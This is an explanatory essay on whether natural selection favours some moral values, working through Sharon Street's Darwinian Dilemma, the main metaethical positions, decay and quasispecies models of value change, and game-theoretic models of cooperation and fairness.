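# Does natural selection favour some moral values over others, and what would that show? Value attractors and the Darwinian Dilemma

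## What is being claimed, and which ideas does it rest on?

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population when some kinds of member leave more successors than others. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are about, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know it. The two subjects meet because a person's values affect how long she lives, whether she has children, what she teaches them and whether strangers want to be like her. So selection can act on values much as it acts on beaks and leaves, and it may favour some moralities over others whatever their merits. Philosophers disagree about what would follow. Sharon Street's much-discussed paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) uses the evolutionary origin of human values to argue against the view that moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes.

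In a simple thought experiment, three settlements of a thousand people each are free to adopt any morality they like. People in the childless settlement think it wrong to have children. People in the hands-off settlement think it wrong to press values on the young, and many of the young leave. In the family settlement, parents raise their children in the local code, and neighbours make an effort with anyone who wavers. Every code loses followers on balance, the childless code at 5 per cent a year, the hands-off code at 2 per cent and the family code at half of one per cent. After a century about 6 people hold the childless code, 133 the hands-off code and 606 the family code. The family code has shrunk too, but its share of the population has risen from a third to four-fifths because the other codes lost followers faster, though nobody refuted them.

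Discussions of whether natural selection favours some moral values often fail to separate three claims. The first is a prediction that selection makes some values attractors, meaning roughly that populations move towards them from many different starting points. The second is a debunking claim that the evolutionary origin of human values poses a problem for moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. The third is a constructive claim, which offers an account of morality to replace or repair realism. That account is either moral naturalism, which identifies moral facts with natural ones, or constructivism, which derives moral truth from agents' own attitudes.

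A person can accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two. Someone might expect the family code to prevail, think it wicked, and hold that its wickedness is a fact its success can't change. She accepts the prediction and remains a traditional moral realist. The debunking claim is about how selection shaped the ancestors of people now living, so a debunker can believe that modern culture changes too fast for any population to settle on stable values. She also doesn't have to become a naturalist or a constructivist. The philosopher Richard Joyce draws a sceptical conclusion from the same evolutionary material. People reached both versions of the constructive claim without relying on Darwin. John Rawls and Christine Korsgaard developed constructivism from Kant's work, and Aristotelian and Confucian ethics already had naturalistic elements.

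One can also accept the evolutionary story without accepting the debunking claim. David Copp and David Enoch both defend realism while granting, at least for the sake of argument, that evolution heavily influenced moral beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, there are "no simple or straightforward moves" from explaining how moral thought arose to justifying moral claims or settling what morality is.

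G. E. Moore gave philosophers a standard way of showing the gap in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Whatever natural property something has, it still seems to make sense to ask whether the thing is good. A person can agree that the family code will outlast its rivals and still wonder, without confusion, whether it deserves to. Moore called the step from a natural property to goodness the "naturalistic fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, following the philosopher W. K. Frankena, explains that this name is too strong, because an argument of this kind usually has an unstated premise that makes it valid once added. Here the premise would be something like "whatever lasts is good". Anyone who wants to get from the prediction to a moral conclusion has to state that premise and defend it, which a naturalist may be willing to try.

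### When selection acts on values

The usual statement of the conditions for selection comes from the biologist Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (difference in success), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population changes. Short summaries like this go back to Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and Lewontin's is perhaps the most often cited, as Godfrey-Smith notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007).

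The conditions for natural selection are less demanding than the phrase "struggle for existence" suggests. Selection doesn't require scarcity or combat, which is why the three settlements never had to meet. Two strains of bacteria can grow in more broth than either could ever use, and selection still occurs if one divides faster. Selection doesn't require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. An ordinary strain and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the ordinary strain took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, from an even start and with unlimited supplies, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary strain by about 40,000 to one within an hour. Without the chemical,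 the mutant had no advantage. Whether a type succeeds depends on its setting, and the same is true of moralities.

An agent's value system is the set of things that it treats as good, bad, required or forbidden, and that guide what it does. People differ in their value systems, and these differences show in how they act. Heredity needs more careful treatment, because values pass between people in several ways.

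Values can be passed on through genes. Street describes basic evaluative tendencies that need no language, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young, or a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its offspring calls for a response. She thinks it plausible that, for much of evolutionary history, individuals differed in these tendencies partly because their genes differed. She does not think this of worked-out judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you", where culture and upbringing probably account for most of the variation. Values can therefore also be passed on through teaching. They can spread by imitation too. *Moral Enhancement*, a paper that forecasts how people would use technologies for altering their own moral dispositions, assumes that they would be more likely to adopt a disposition if those who already had it seemed to be doing well. Finally, an agent that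 could copy itself would pass on all its values almost perfectly.

Street writes that a trait must be genetically heritable for natural selection to act on it, whereas Lewontin requires only a correlation between parents and offspring, which he says cultural inheritance can produce. Street's narrower definition is enough for her argument, which concerns the distant origins of human feelings. The prediction needs Lewontin's definition, because most of the moral codes that now compete for followers spread by teaching and example. It also needs a wider notion of success that counts followers as well as offspring, since a celibate teacher with fifty pupils can spread her value system without passing on any genes.

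Selection can act on values only if people hold different ones. Those differences must also affect what people do or whom they persuade, because otherwise a moral code gains on its rivals only by luck. Finally, values must be passed on. If children and pupils picked theirs at random, a code's success in one generation would not help it in the next.

### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a mix of value systems towards which a population moves from many different starting points. The population is like a ball on hilly ground, which rolls to the bottom of a valley and stays there because every way out leads up. The ball's position represents the current mix of value systems, the slope represents everything that makes some of them lose holders faster than others, and the valley bottom is the attractor. If a plague or a gifted preacher shifts the mix a little way from the attractor, the same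 pressures bring it back. Lancaster University's *Attractor* includes this recovery from disturbance in the definition.

The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the population ends up at a given attractor. On the map, it is all the land that drains into the valley. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, describes the high ground between valleys as separating one basin from the next.

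In the three settlements, as long as the family code has some followers and the rates of loss stay constant, nearly all the remaining people end up in the family code, so its basin of attraction covers almost every starting mix. Conventions can have more than one attractor. Someone who drives on the opposite side of the road from nearly everyone else is likely to crash, so driving on the left and driving on the right are both attractors. Which one a population reaches depends on where it began, though small fluctuations can tip it either way if it is near the boundary between the two basins.

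The prediction can therefore be true even if not everyone ends up with the same morality. There may be several valleys, and history may determine which one values settle in. The valleys can also move, as they did for the RNA strains when the experimenters added the chemical. That values settle at the bottom of a valley doesn't imply that they are better than those on the slopes.

### Four readings of one judgement

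Suppose Tom promised to repay a loan and could easily do so, but doesn't. His lender says that breaking a promise is wrong. What would make her right?

A moral realist thinks that she may well be right, and that the truth of what she says does not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. Street uses this term for desires, approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, and judgements about what is valuable or what is a reason for what. Realists disagree about what kind of fact is involved. For a non-naturalist, the wrongness of Tom's conduct is a moral fact that does not reduce to any other kind of fact. A complete scientific description of the episode would include his words, the unpaid debt and the lender's fury, but not this moral fact. On Street's account of the view, the fact also plays no part in causing anything.

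For a moral naturalist, the wrongness is identical with, or made up of, some of those natural facts. It might consist in the damage that promise-breaking does to forms of cooperation that people need. Naturalists often draw a comparison with water and H<sub>2</sub>O. People talked about water long before chemists discovered what it was, and wrongness may likewise have a nature that people can't learn just from knowing the word. "Natural" usually means whatever scientific methods can investigate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) finds little agreement beyond that and concludes that it is "all a bit of a muddle".

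Constructivists also agree with the lender, but for a different reason. They hold that moral truth is what follows from an agent's own evaluative attitudes when these are tested against each other. Tom relies on other people's promises, resents it when they let him down, and thinks that like cases deserve like treatment. If he worked all this through, he would have to condemn what he did. An agent who has revised their judgements and principles until they fit together has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think of it, but whose price of $1,000 depends on them. Constructivist wrongness is more like the price, except that a price depends on what people actually think and wrongness depends on what their attitudes commit them to.

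Constructivists disagree about how far the commitments reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) contrasts Korsgaard, who holds that anyone who values anything must on reflection value humanity, with Street, who holds that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued suffering would have reason to torture people. Constructivists also disagree about whether their view is a form of realism. Rawls meant his constructivism as an alternative to both realism and antirealism, and Copp calls his own version realist. Street counts constructivism as antirealist, and her argument about evolution relies on that classification.

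An error theorist thinks the lender is mistaken. Her judgement aims at the truth and misses, because nothing in the world has the property of wrongness, much as an atheist thinks that sincere talk of God's love aims at the truth and misses. The error theorist may still dislike people who default on loans. (Noncognitivists such as A. J. Ayer go further and deny that the judgement aims at truth in the first place. They take it to express disapproval.)

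A naturalist view of value can be antirealist. If goodness were whatever a person approves of, it would be a natural fact, since approval is a psychological state, but it would change whenever the approval did. Street sorts such views by asking whether a change in attitudes would change which natural facts are the moral ones. Her example is Peter Railton's account, on which what is good for a person is roughly what she would desire to desire if she had full information. If Ann, fully informed, would want to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good. If she changed so much that she would no longer want this even when fully informed, it would stop being part of her good. By Street's test, the account is therefore antirealist, even though the facts it appeals to are natural. A realist naturalist has to say that a long life would remain part of Ann's good even if she, fully informed,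 did not care about it at all.

Street also rules out a naturalist view that ties the word "good" to whatever natural facts human attitudes pick out today. On this view, those facts would have been good even if people had evolved to care about something else. But creatures who did care about something else could tie their own word to their own concerns in the same way. The two groups would then mean different things rather than disagree, and there would be no further standard to show that either was mistaken.

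### What "independent of attitudes" means

Realists claim that an act can be wrong independently of the whole set of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection. Constructivists deny this, but they accept the weaker claim that a moral truth holds whether or not I now believe it. If Tom feels entirely comfortable about keeping the money, a constructivist can still tell him that he is wrong, because his other attitudes imply that he shouldn't keep it.

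A second attempt, that moral truths have nothing to do with minds, is too strong, because promises require minds and whether an act is wrong often depends on what the agent intended. Street uses the judgement that Hitler was morally depraved to distinguish two ways a moral truth might depend on minds. Realists agree that the truth of this judgement depends partly on Hitler's own attitudes, since they are among the facts it is about. It would have been false if he had valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide. But realists hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever stance anyone takes towards the matter, including Hitler himself, now or after any amount of reflection. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau calls this stance-independence.

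Suppose that selection works on the family code for a thousand years and leaves descendants who see nothing wrong with breaking promises to outsiders, and whose attitudes give them no reason to object, however long they reflect. For a constructivist like Street, breaking such a promise is then not wrong for them. A realist will answer that if it was wrong before and does the same harm now, it is still wrong, and the descendants no longer recognise a moral truth. An error theorist thinks there was never a moral truth to recognise. So only the realist has to explain why attitudes shaped by selection should match truths that don't depend on attitudes. Street's dilemma is a challenge to give that explanation.

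## Why would the values that decay most slowly come to dominate?

In the three settlements, the family code came to dominate only because its rivals lost followers faster. The general prediction is that selection favours whichever values lose followers most slowly, so that after long enough most people will hold them, whatever moralities people started with.

Nobody seems to have published a canonical statement of the argument in this form, so what follows is a reconstruction from two standard parts, exponential decay and a model of copying with errors. Manfred Eigen published the model in 1971 to describe the first stages of life, and virologists later took it up. *Huge progeny production during the transient of a quasi-species model* (2010), a paper on viral infection, counts cultural traits among the things that can evolve by copying, mutation and selection.

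A few writers come close to the argument. *The Viability Criterion* (2025), a blog post, proposes judging value systems by their stability under selection pressure. It predicts that values centred on complexity, intelligence and coherence are a "long-run attractor", and that coercion and deception tend to destroy the conditions they depend on. But it gives no equations or rates of loss, so its list of lasting values is a conjecture. *Evolutionary Values*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, makes the weaker claim that basic values can't be derived from nature but must be consistent with natural selection. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss a different sort of moral attractor. Davidad expects minds to converge on it by reflecting, which could happen even if every value system lost holders at the same rate.

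### Decay on its own

Let x(t) be the number of people who hold a value system at time t. Its decay rate, λ, is the net share of holders it loses per unit of time. Deaths, conversions to other codes and children who don't take up their parents' values all raise λ, while births and recruits lower it. If λ stays constant, then

x(t) = x(0)e<sup>−λt</sup>.

When λ is 0.01 per generation, the value system loses about 1 per cent of its holders each generation. A negative λ means the number of holders is growing.

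To see what happens to shares, divide the number of people who hold A by the number who hold B:

x<sub>A</sub>(t) / x<sub>B</sub>(t) = [x<sub>A</sub>(0) / x<sub>B</sub>(0)] × e<sup>(λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>A</sub>)t</sup>.

Only the difference between the two decay rates appears on the right-hand side. A plague that kills a tenth of everyone, or a run of good harvests that makes every family larger, changes the population's size but not the ratio. So the argument also holds for a growing population. "Slowest-decaying" and "fastest-growing" describe the same value system, the one with the smallest λ. Its ratio to every rival grows without limit from any nonzero number of initial holders.

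Suppose value A starts with 1 per cent of the population and loses 1 per cent of its holders each generation. Value B starts with 49 per cent and loses 2 per cent each generation, and value C starts with 50 per cent and loses 5 per cent. The last column assumes a starting population of a million and no births or recruits beyond those already counted in the rates.

| Generation | A's share | B's share | C's share | People left |
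|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49% | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 5% | 91% | 4% | 71,600 |
| 200 | 13% | 86% | 0.2% | 10,000 |
| 383 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 430 |
| 600 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 27 |

A overtakes B after about 383 generations. B peaks at 91 per cent around generation 120, and someone observing the population then might have concluded that B would win. B rises at first because a value system gains share whenever its decay rate is below the population average. If p is a value system's share, λ is its decay rate and λ̄ is the current average, then p changes at the rate p(λ̄ − λ). The average starts at about 3.5 per cent, above B's 2 per cent. As C disappears, the average falls towards 2 per cent and B loses its advantage to A. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) gives the general result that, when types reproduce independently, a single type survives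 and average fitness never falls along the way.

Starting numbers matter much less than rates. If A had begun ten thousand times rarer, with one person in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would have needed about 1,290 generations to catch up with B, only a little over three times as long. Halving the gap between the two decay rates doubles the wait. The original 383 generations, at 25 years each, come to roughly 9,600 years, most of the time since people began to farm. A difference of one percentage point could therefore easily go unnoticed for the whole of recorded history, even though it is decisive in the long run.

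Data on how fast values decay are scarce. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* reports an informal count of people committed to giving money away. Over five years, 9 of 16 people who had been giving about 50 per cent stayed near that level, as did 8 of 22 who had been giving about 10 per cent. At a constant rate, those losses come to about 11 per cent a year for the large givers and 18 per cent for the small ones, and the ratio of large givers to small would double every eight years. Groups this small could differ by this much through chance. The count also tracked donations rather than convictions, and it left out new recruits, so it gives gross losses, whereas λ is a net figure. Perhaps more usefully, most of the people asked had been very confident that they would stay altruistic, so people may be poor judges of their own λ.

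### Letting people switch

The simple model assumes that each value system loses holders independently and gains none from the others. But people who abandon one value system usually take up another, so one system's losses are partly another's gains, and the size of the gain depends on how many people there are to convert. The model also can't produce a new value system, because one that starts with no holders never gains any.

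Eigen's model handles both problems. It describes long molecules that copy themselves, sometimes wrongly, so that one type keeps producing another. As *The quasispecies distribution* (2016) explains, the number of molecules of any type depends on faithful copies of that type plus faulty copies of all the others. For values, the molecules become people, and the faulty copies become children or pupils who end up with a different morality from their teachers. Biologists call the resulting mix of types a quasispecies, and the equation that governs it is a form of the replicator-mutator equation.

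Suppose there are just two value systems. People who hold A leave 3 per cent more successors each generation than there were of them, and people who hold B exactly replace themselves. Of A's offspring, 2 per cent switch to B. Of B's offspring, 0.5 per cent switch to A. (An "offspring" here can be a pupil.) Then

- next generation's A = 1.0094 × A + 0.005 × B
- next generation's B = 0.0206 × A + 0.995 × B.

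The 1.0094 is 1.03 × 0.98, the number of successors per holder of A who keep A. The 0.0206 is 1.03 × 0.02, the number who switch to B. The four numbers, laid out in a square, form a matrix. With fifty value systems, the matrix would have 2,500 entries, each giving the number of new holders of one value system left by each holder of the same or another system.

If 488 people hold A and 512 hold B, a generation later there are about 495 and 519. Both groups have grown by 1.5 per cent, so the mix has not changed, and it won't change in the next generation either. Such a mix is called an eigenvector of the matrix, and its growth factor, here 1.015, is its eigenvalue. The mix is an example of a value mode, a pattern of values that grows or shrinks at a single rate.

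The two-code matrix has one other mode, which describes how far a population is from the steady mix. It pairs a surplus of A with a shortage of B, so it can't be a population itself. Its growth factor is 0.990, so it shrinks by 1 per cent a generation while the steady mix grows by 1.5 per cent. Every starting population is some amount of the steady mix plus or minus some amount of this distortion. Palpal-latoco and Vega (2026), in *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics*, write the general solution in this way, as a weighted sum of modes that each change exponentially. The starting population determines the weights but not the rates. In time the dominant mode, which has the largest eigenvalue, swamps the others for the same reason that A swamped B and C in the first example, though the decay argument now applies to mixes of values instead of single value systems.

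If everyone in a population starts with A, just under 52 per cent have A after 100 generations. If everyone starts with B, 40 per cent have A by then. After 200 generations the figures are 49 and 48 per cent, and the difference keeps shrinking. *A Finite Population Model of Molecular Evolution* (2012) points out that in the same kind of model, the starting mix affects the mix at any finite time but not the final mix.

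The general guarantee comes from the Perron-Frobenius theorem. If people can get from every value system to every other, perhaps through several more, and at least some successors keep the values they were taught, then exactly one mode consists entirely of positive numbers of people. It has the largest growth factor, and every starting population approaches it. Roughly, this is because after enough generations every population has at least a few people in every value system, so it must include some of the fastest-growing mode.

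The premise that agents can adopt any morality matters here because it lets people move from one morality to another. Suppose nobody in the example ever moved from B to A. A population that began entirely in B would stay there for good, although A grows faster. One that began with even a few holders of A would settle at 31 per cent A. The long-run outcome would therefore depend on the starting population. Once even a few people move from B to A, a population that began entirely in B no longer stays there.

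"Can adopt" has to mean that some people actually do, because selection cannot act on a morality that is merely thinkable and that nobody drifts into in any generation. The theorem in its usual form also covers only finitely many types, whereas there may well be infinitely many possible moralities. The guarantee is weaker for infinitely many types. *Quasispecies on class-dependent fitness landscapes* (2015) derives a condition, in one such model, under which no quasispecies can form.

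### More switching, less selection

In the two-code example, selection alone would take A to 100 per cent. Switching alone, with both groups growing equally fast, would leave A at 20 per cent, because A's offspring are four times as likely to switch as B's. With both selection and switching, A settles at about 49 per cent. For given growth rates, the result depends on how often people switch.

| A's offspring who switch to B | B's offspring who switch to A | A's long-run share |
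|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 93% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 20% | 5% | 21.5% |

In the bottom row, A has the same growth advantage as in the other rows, but it has almost no effect. This is because people change their minds so often that the next century's moralities depend almost entirely on which way people tend to switch.

Palpal-latoco and Vega's concept of an influx rate helps explain why the middle row is so close to half. A type's influx rate is the sum of its faithful copying and everything that flows into it from other types. They show that if all the influx rates are equal, the types end up equally common. In the middle row, A's influx rate is 1.0144 and B's is 1.0156. B grows more slowly than A but receives far more converts, and the two advantages nearly cancel.

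Sometimes a faster-growing type disappears entirely. Suppose again that nobody returns from B to A. Then A survives only if each holder has more than one successor who keeps to A, so the share who switch to B must be below about 2.9 per cent. When 2 per cent switch, A settles at 31 per cent of the population. At 2.5 per cent it settles at 14 per cent, and at 3 per cent it dies out, even though its holders still have more offspring than anyone else. Biologists call this limit the error threshold. In Eigen's setting it is the copying error rate beyond which a population loses its fittest type.

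We shouldn't rely too heavily on the error threshold. In the example, it depends on none of B's offspring converting to A. If 0.5 per cent of them do, A keeps about 32 per cent of the population at the error rate that would otherwise eliminate it. Palpal-latoco and Vega note that most work on the threshold assumes a landscape with a single peak, and that other researchers have shown that no such threshold exists in general. The more modest point in the table, that frequent switching can keep the most successful morality from dominating, does carry over to values.

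Switching also changes what selection favours. Suppose that A and B exist alongside a pair of more relaxed codes, and that people almost never move between the two pairs. Both relaxed codes grow by 2 per cent a generation, and people who give up one of them take up the other. A grows faster, at 3 per cent, but it keeps losing people to B, where growth stops, so the A and B pair as a whole grows by only 1.5 per cent. The relaxed pair therefore comes to dominate, doubling its ratio to the other pair about every 130 generations. *Equations of Evolutionary Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2017) states the general principle that selection acts on the quasispecies as a whole. A morality's prospects therefore depend partly on what its lapsed followers come to believe. The model predicts that the slowest-decaying mode will dominate, rather than the slowest-decaying value system, and that mode may contain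 many different value systems.

The argument requires that people be free to change their values, because otherwise the outcome depends on where they began. But Lewontin's conditions require heredity, and every change of values is a failure of heredity. The Perron-Frobenius theorem applies with any amount of switching above zero, while selection has a strong effect only if switching is rare compared with the differences in growth. The argument therefore works best for agents who could adopt any morality but rarely change the one they have.

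It also matters why people switch moral codes. If they tend to copy whoever is flourishing, their conversions lower the decay rate of successful codes and reinforce selection. If they switch because they have thought hard about ethics, the long-run mix of codes will reflect the conclusions they reach. In *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether natural selection will shape AI systems, Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that an evolutionary process resembles Darwin's standard cases less the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. The equations can still describe a population of careful moral reasoners, but the reasoning that sets the switching rates would then explain most of the result.

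### What the model takes for granted

The prediction can fail if the environment or the rates change, if too little time has passed, or if success depends on who else is present.

A value system's decay rate depends on its setting, as the RNA experiment showed, and settings change. If A loses 1 per cent of its holders in nine generations out of ten and 15 per cent in the tenth, when there is a famine, its average loss is about 2.5 per cent a generation, and B, with its steady 2 per cent, beats it in the long run. If the environment varies around a stable pattern, the argument still holds, but with average decay rates in place of constant ones. If the environment keeps changing in new ways, there may never be a winner, because the attractor keeps shifting before the population reaches it. In the first example, A overtakes B only if the gap between their average losses holds for nearly ten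 thousand years.

Rates can also change while the environment stays the same, because holders of the same code differ in how firmly they hold it. Suppose that half of C's followers are lukewarm and lose 9.5 per cent of their number a generation, while the other half are devout and lose 0.5 per cent. C's overall rate of loss starts at 5 per cent, as in the first example. But the lukewarm dwindle faster, so C's rate falls towards 0.5 per cent even though nobody has become more devout. C, which looked weakest in the first census, passes B in generation 44 and stays ahead of both rivals from then on. The same sorting may affect the figures for lapsed donors, since the people most likely to stop giving may have stopped in the first few years. Holders who deliberately protect their values from change would also alter the rates.

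"Enough time" raises two worries. First, people live at a particular date, perhaps long before the dominant mode has taken over, so the moralities they see around them may owe more to the starting point than to selection. Second, Palpal-latoco and Vega note that equations of this kind describe very large populations, where luck averages out. The first example ends with 27 people, and in a group that small a single shipwreck could determine which morality survives. New moralities are especially vulnerable to chance because they start with few holders. If one person takes up a code whose holders leave on average 3 per cent more successors than needed to replace themselves, and the number of successors varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), the code dies out about 94 times in 100. Free switching helps, because people will keep rediscovering the code until it catches on, but that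 could take a great many more generations.

The model assumes that a type's success does not depend on which other types are present. This assumption simplifies the mathematics more than any other, and it is why the model has only one possible outcome. By contrast, a convention such as which side of the road to drive on has two. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes a form of selection in which a type's success depends on how common it is, which lets many types coexist. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* reports that when rings of replicators compete, and the members of each ring help one another multiply, at most one ring survives, and the starting numbers determine which. Moral codes are largely rules about how to treat other people, so a code's success will often depend on which codes those people hold.

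## Does selection favour cooperation and fairness?

Whether people benefit from keeping promises depends on whether others keep theirs. Evolutionary game theory models such cases by letting a value system's rate of loss vary with the mix of values in the population, which can then have several attractors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the idea to the biologist R. A. Fisher, who explained in 1930 why so many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. When females are in the majority, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common and the advantage disappears. The success of being male depends on how common males are, and the success of being honest may likewise depend on how common honesty is.

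Let p be the share of people who follow some rule of conduct, W their average success given the people they currently meet, and W̄ the average success of the whole population. Then p changes at the rate

p(W − W̄) / W̄.

Game theorists call this the replicator dynamics. It has much the same form as the equation for shares in the decay model, except that W can rise or fall as the mix changes.

A rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can spread. Write π(X|Y) for what a follower of X earns on meeting a follower of Y. John Maynard Smith's definition is that S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, either

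- π(S|S) > π(M|S), or
- π(S|S) = π(M|S) and π(S|M) > π(M|M).

The comparison with S comes first because newcomers are rare and so mostly meet followers of S. Meetings between newcomers matter only if the two rules do equally well against S.

Some games have no such strategy. In rock-paper-scissors every choice loses to another, and three moral codes related in this way might replace one another forever. In other games the stable outcome is a mixture. Suppose pairs of people compete for a prize worth 2 points, and the loser of a fight loses 4 points. A bully does well when nearly everyone else is peaceable, because they give up the prize without a fight. Once nearly everyone is a bully, peaceable people do better because they avoid fights. The population settles at half bullies and half peaceable people.

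### Helping the same neighbour again

In the prisoner's dilemma, two neighbours can each spend 1 unit of effort to give the other 3 units of help. Each gains 2 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, she loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever the other person does, refusing to help ("defecting") saves 1 unit. So if people meet strangers at random and never meet them again, any population that includes some defectors moves towards universal defection, because helpers do worse than average.

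Now suppose that after each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so that a relationship lasts ten rounds on average. Some people play tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever the other person did last. The rest always defect. Over a whole relationship they earn:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Constant defection | 3 | 0 |

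Two tit-for-tat players gain 2 in each of ten rounds. A defector gets 3 out of a tit-for-tat player once and nothing afterwards.

If a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, tit-for-tat players earn an average of 20p − (1 − p), or 21p − 1, while defectors earn 3p. Tit-for-tat therefore does better when more than 1 person in 18 plays it, and defection does better when fewer do. Each rule is evolutionarily stable against the other, so both are attractors.

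The cooperative basin covers about 94 per cent of the possible mixes, but that doesn't make cooperation 94 per cent likely. A population in which everyone defects starts in the other basin, where a single tit-for-tat player will do worse than the defectors. The boundary also depends on how likely people are to meet again. If that chance falls to 0.5, tit-for-tat needs half the population to win, and at one third or below it can't win at all.

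Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable once other rules are available. In a tit-for-tat population with no defectors, someone who helps unconditionally earns the same 20 as everyone else, so unconditional helpers can become more common by chance without selection against them. A defector gets 3 from each tit-for-tat player but 30 from each unconditional helper. Once unconditional helpers make up more than about 63 per cent of the population, defectors earn more than 20 on average and can invade.

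### Many ways to cooperate

An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only her own conduct. According to the folk theorem, if a game is likely enough to continue, almost any achievable division of the gains can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold her to. In the neighbours' game that minimum is zero, since either person can refuse to help.

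Suppose a tenant helps his lord in every round, while the lord helps only in every other round, starting with the first. If either breaks the arrangement, the other never helps again. Over the whole relationship the lord earns about 25 and the tenant about 6, whereas each would earn 20 if they cooperated equally. But the tenant can't bring about equal cooperation by refusing to help. Breaking the arrangement would gain him at most a single payoff of 3, so he does better to go on helping.

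This seriously weakens the case that repeated dealings lead every society to one morality. Such dealings make cooperation possible, but the cooperation can be fair or grossly unfair, and each arrangement may come with a moral code under which it is right. The theorem shows that these equilibria exist, but not that they are equally likely. It also leaves open how large their basins of attraction are and whether the equilibria survive mistakes and newcomers.

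The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied basins directly, in a game about dividing a cake. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes his model and tests it with another. In the game, two people each demand a share of the cake without consulting the other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get their share, and otherwise neither gets anything. In the simplest version, modest people demand a third, fair people demand half and greedy people demand two thirds. They pair off at random, have offspring in proportion to the cake they receive, and pass on their demands unchanged.

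The two attractors are a population in which everyone demands half and an even mixture of greedy and modest people. In the mixture, everybody averages a third of a cake, and a third of the cake is wasted. Everyone would be better off if all were fair, but a lone fair person gets half a cake only when she meets somebody modest, so she averages a quarter and leaves fewer offspring than her neighbours.

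In the smooth form of the replicator dynamics, about 72 per cent of possible starting mixes lead to equal division, and the other 28 per cent lead to the greedy and modest mixture. These figures count every starting mix as equally likely, though there is no reason to assume this was true in real history. So selection favours fairness here, but not from every starting point.

Skyrms found that equal division evolves more often if people tend to meet their own type. In his formula, a person's chance of doing so is p + e(1 − p), where p is the type's share of the population and e measures the correlation. If fair people are a tenth of the population and e is 0.2, they meet each other 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. When e is 0.2 or higher, as D'Arms and colleagues confirm, the mixture of greedy and modest people virtually disappears as an outcome, and nearly every population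 that starts with all three types ends in equal division.

This happens because greedy people depend on meeting modest ones, so they do worse when they meet each other more often. The mixture then shifts to about 62 per cent modest and 38 per cent greedy. A rare fair person now averages 0.35 of a cake, slightly more than the third that everyone else averages, so fairness can spread even when almost nobody is fair at first.

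But there may be no good reason to expect this kind of correlation. D'Arms and colleagues question it, and their model also allows for types that avoid their own kind. Greedy people have a motive to do so, since they get cake only when they meet someone modest. D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that a tendency to demand half a cake amounts to a concept of justice. A person could demand half because it usually works, without thinking that anyone deserves it.

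### Kin and groups

Families are one source of correlation. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping a relative when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely they are related. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, r must exceed a third, so selection can favour helping a full sibling (r = 1/2) but not a half-sibling (1/4) or a cousin (1/8). For values that spread by teaching, r is instead how much likelier than average the person helped is to hold the helper's values, so a sect whose members help one another can behave like a family. Correlation also helps cooperation to get started. In the neighbours' game, tit-for-tat can spread from a handful of players if slightly more than 1 in 21 of their partnerships are with each other. But kin selection favours partiality, and a morality shaped by it alone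 would offer little to strangers.

Group selection can favour cooperation beyond the family. Take two villages of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Everyone would otherwise leave two successors, but each cooperator gives up one of hers and so enables the village to have three more, shared equally among its members. After a generation, cooperators have fallen from 80 to 76 per cent of the first village and from 20 to 13 per cent of the second. But their share of the two villages combined has risen from 50 to 51 per cent, because the more cooperative village grew much faster. This gain can't last if the villages stay separate, since the cooperators' share keeps falling inside both. Something has to keep the villages different, such as cooperators moving away together, villagers punishing defectors, or failing villages copying the customs of successful ones. The resulting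 cooperation need only extend to fellow villagers, since a village that cooperates to rob its neighbours also grows.

### Is ethics an attractor for any intelligent agent?

In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Mark Waser (2009) makes the much broader claim that acting ethically is an attractor for intelligent agents that pursue goals, and that people behave badly only because they lack foresight or intelligence. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), he again supports this by arguing that an agent that never asks for help and doesn't care about others can get away with it only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

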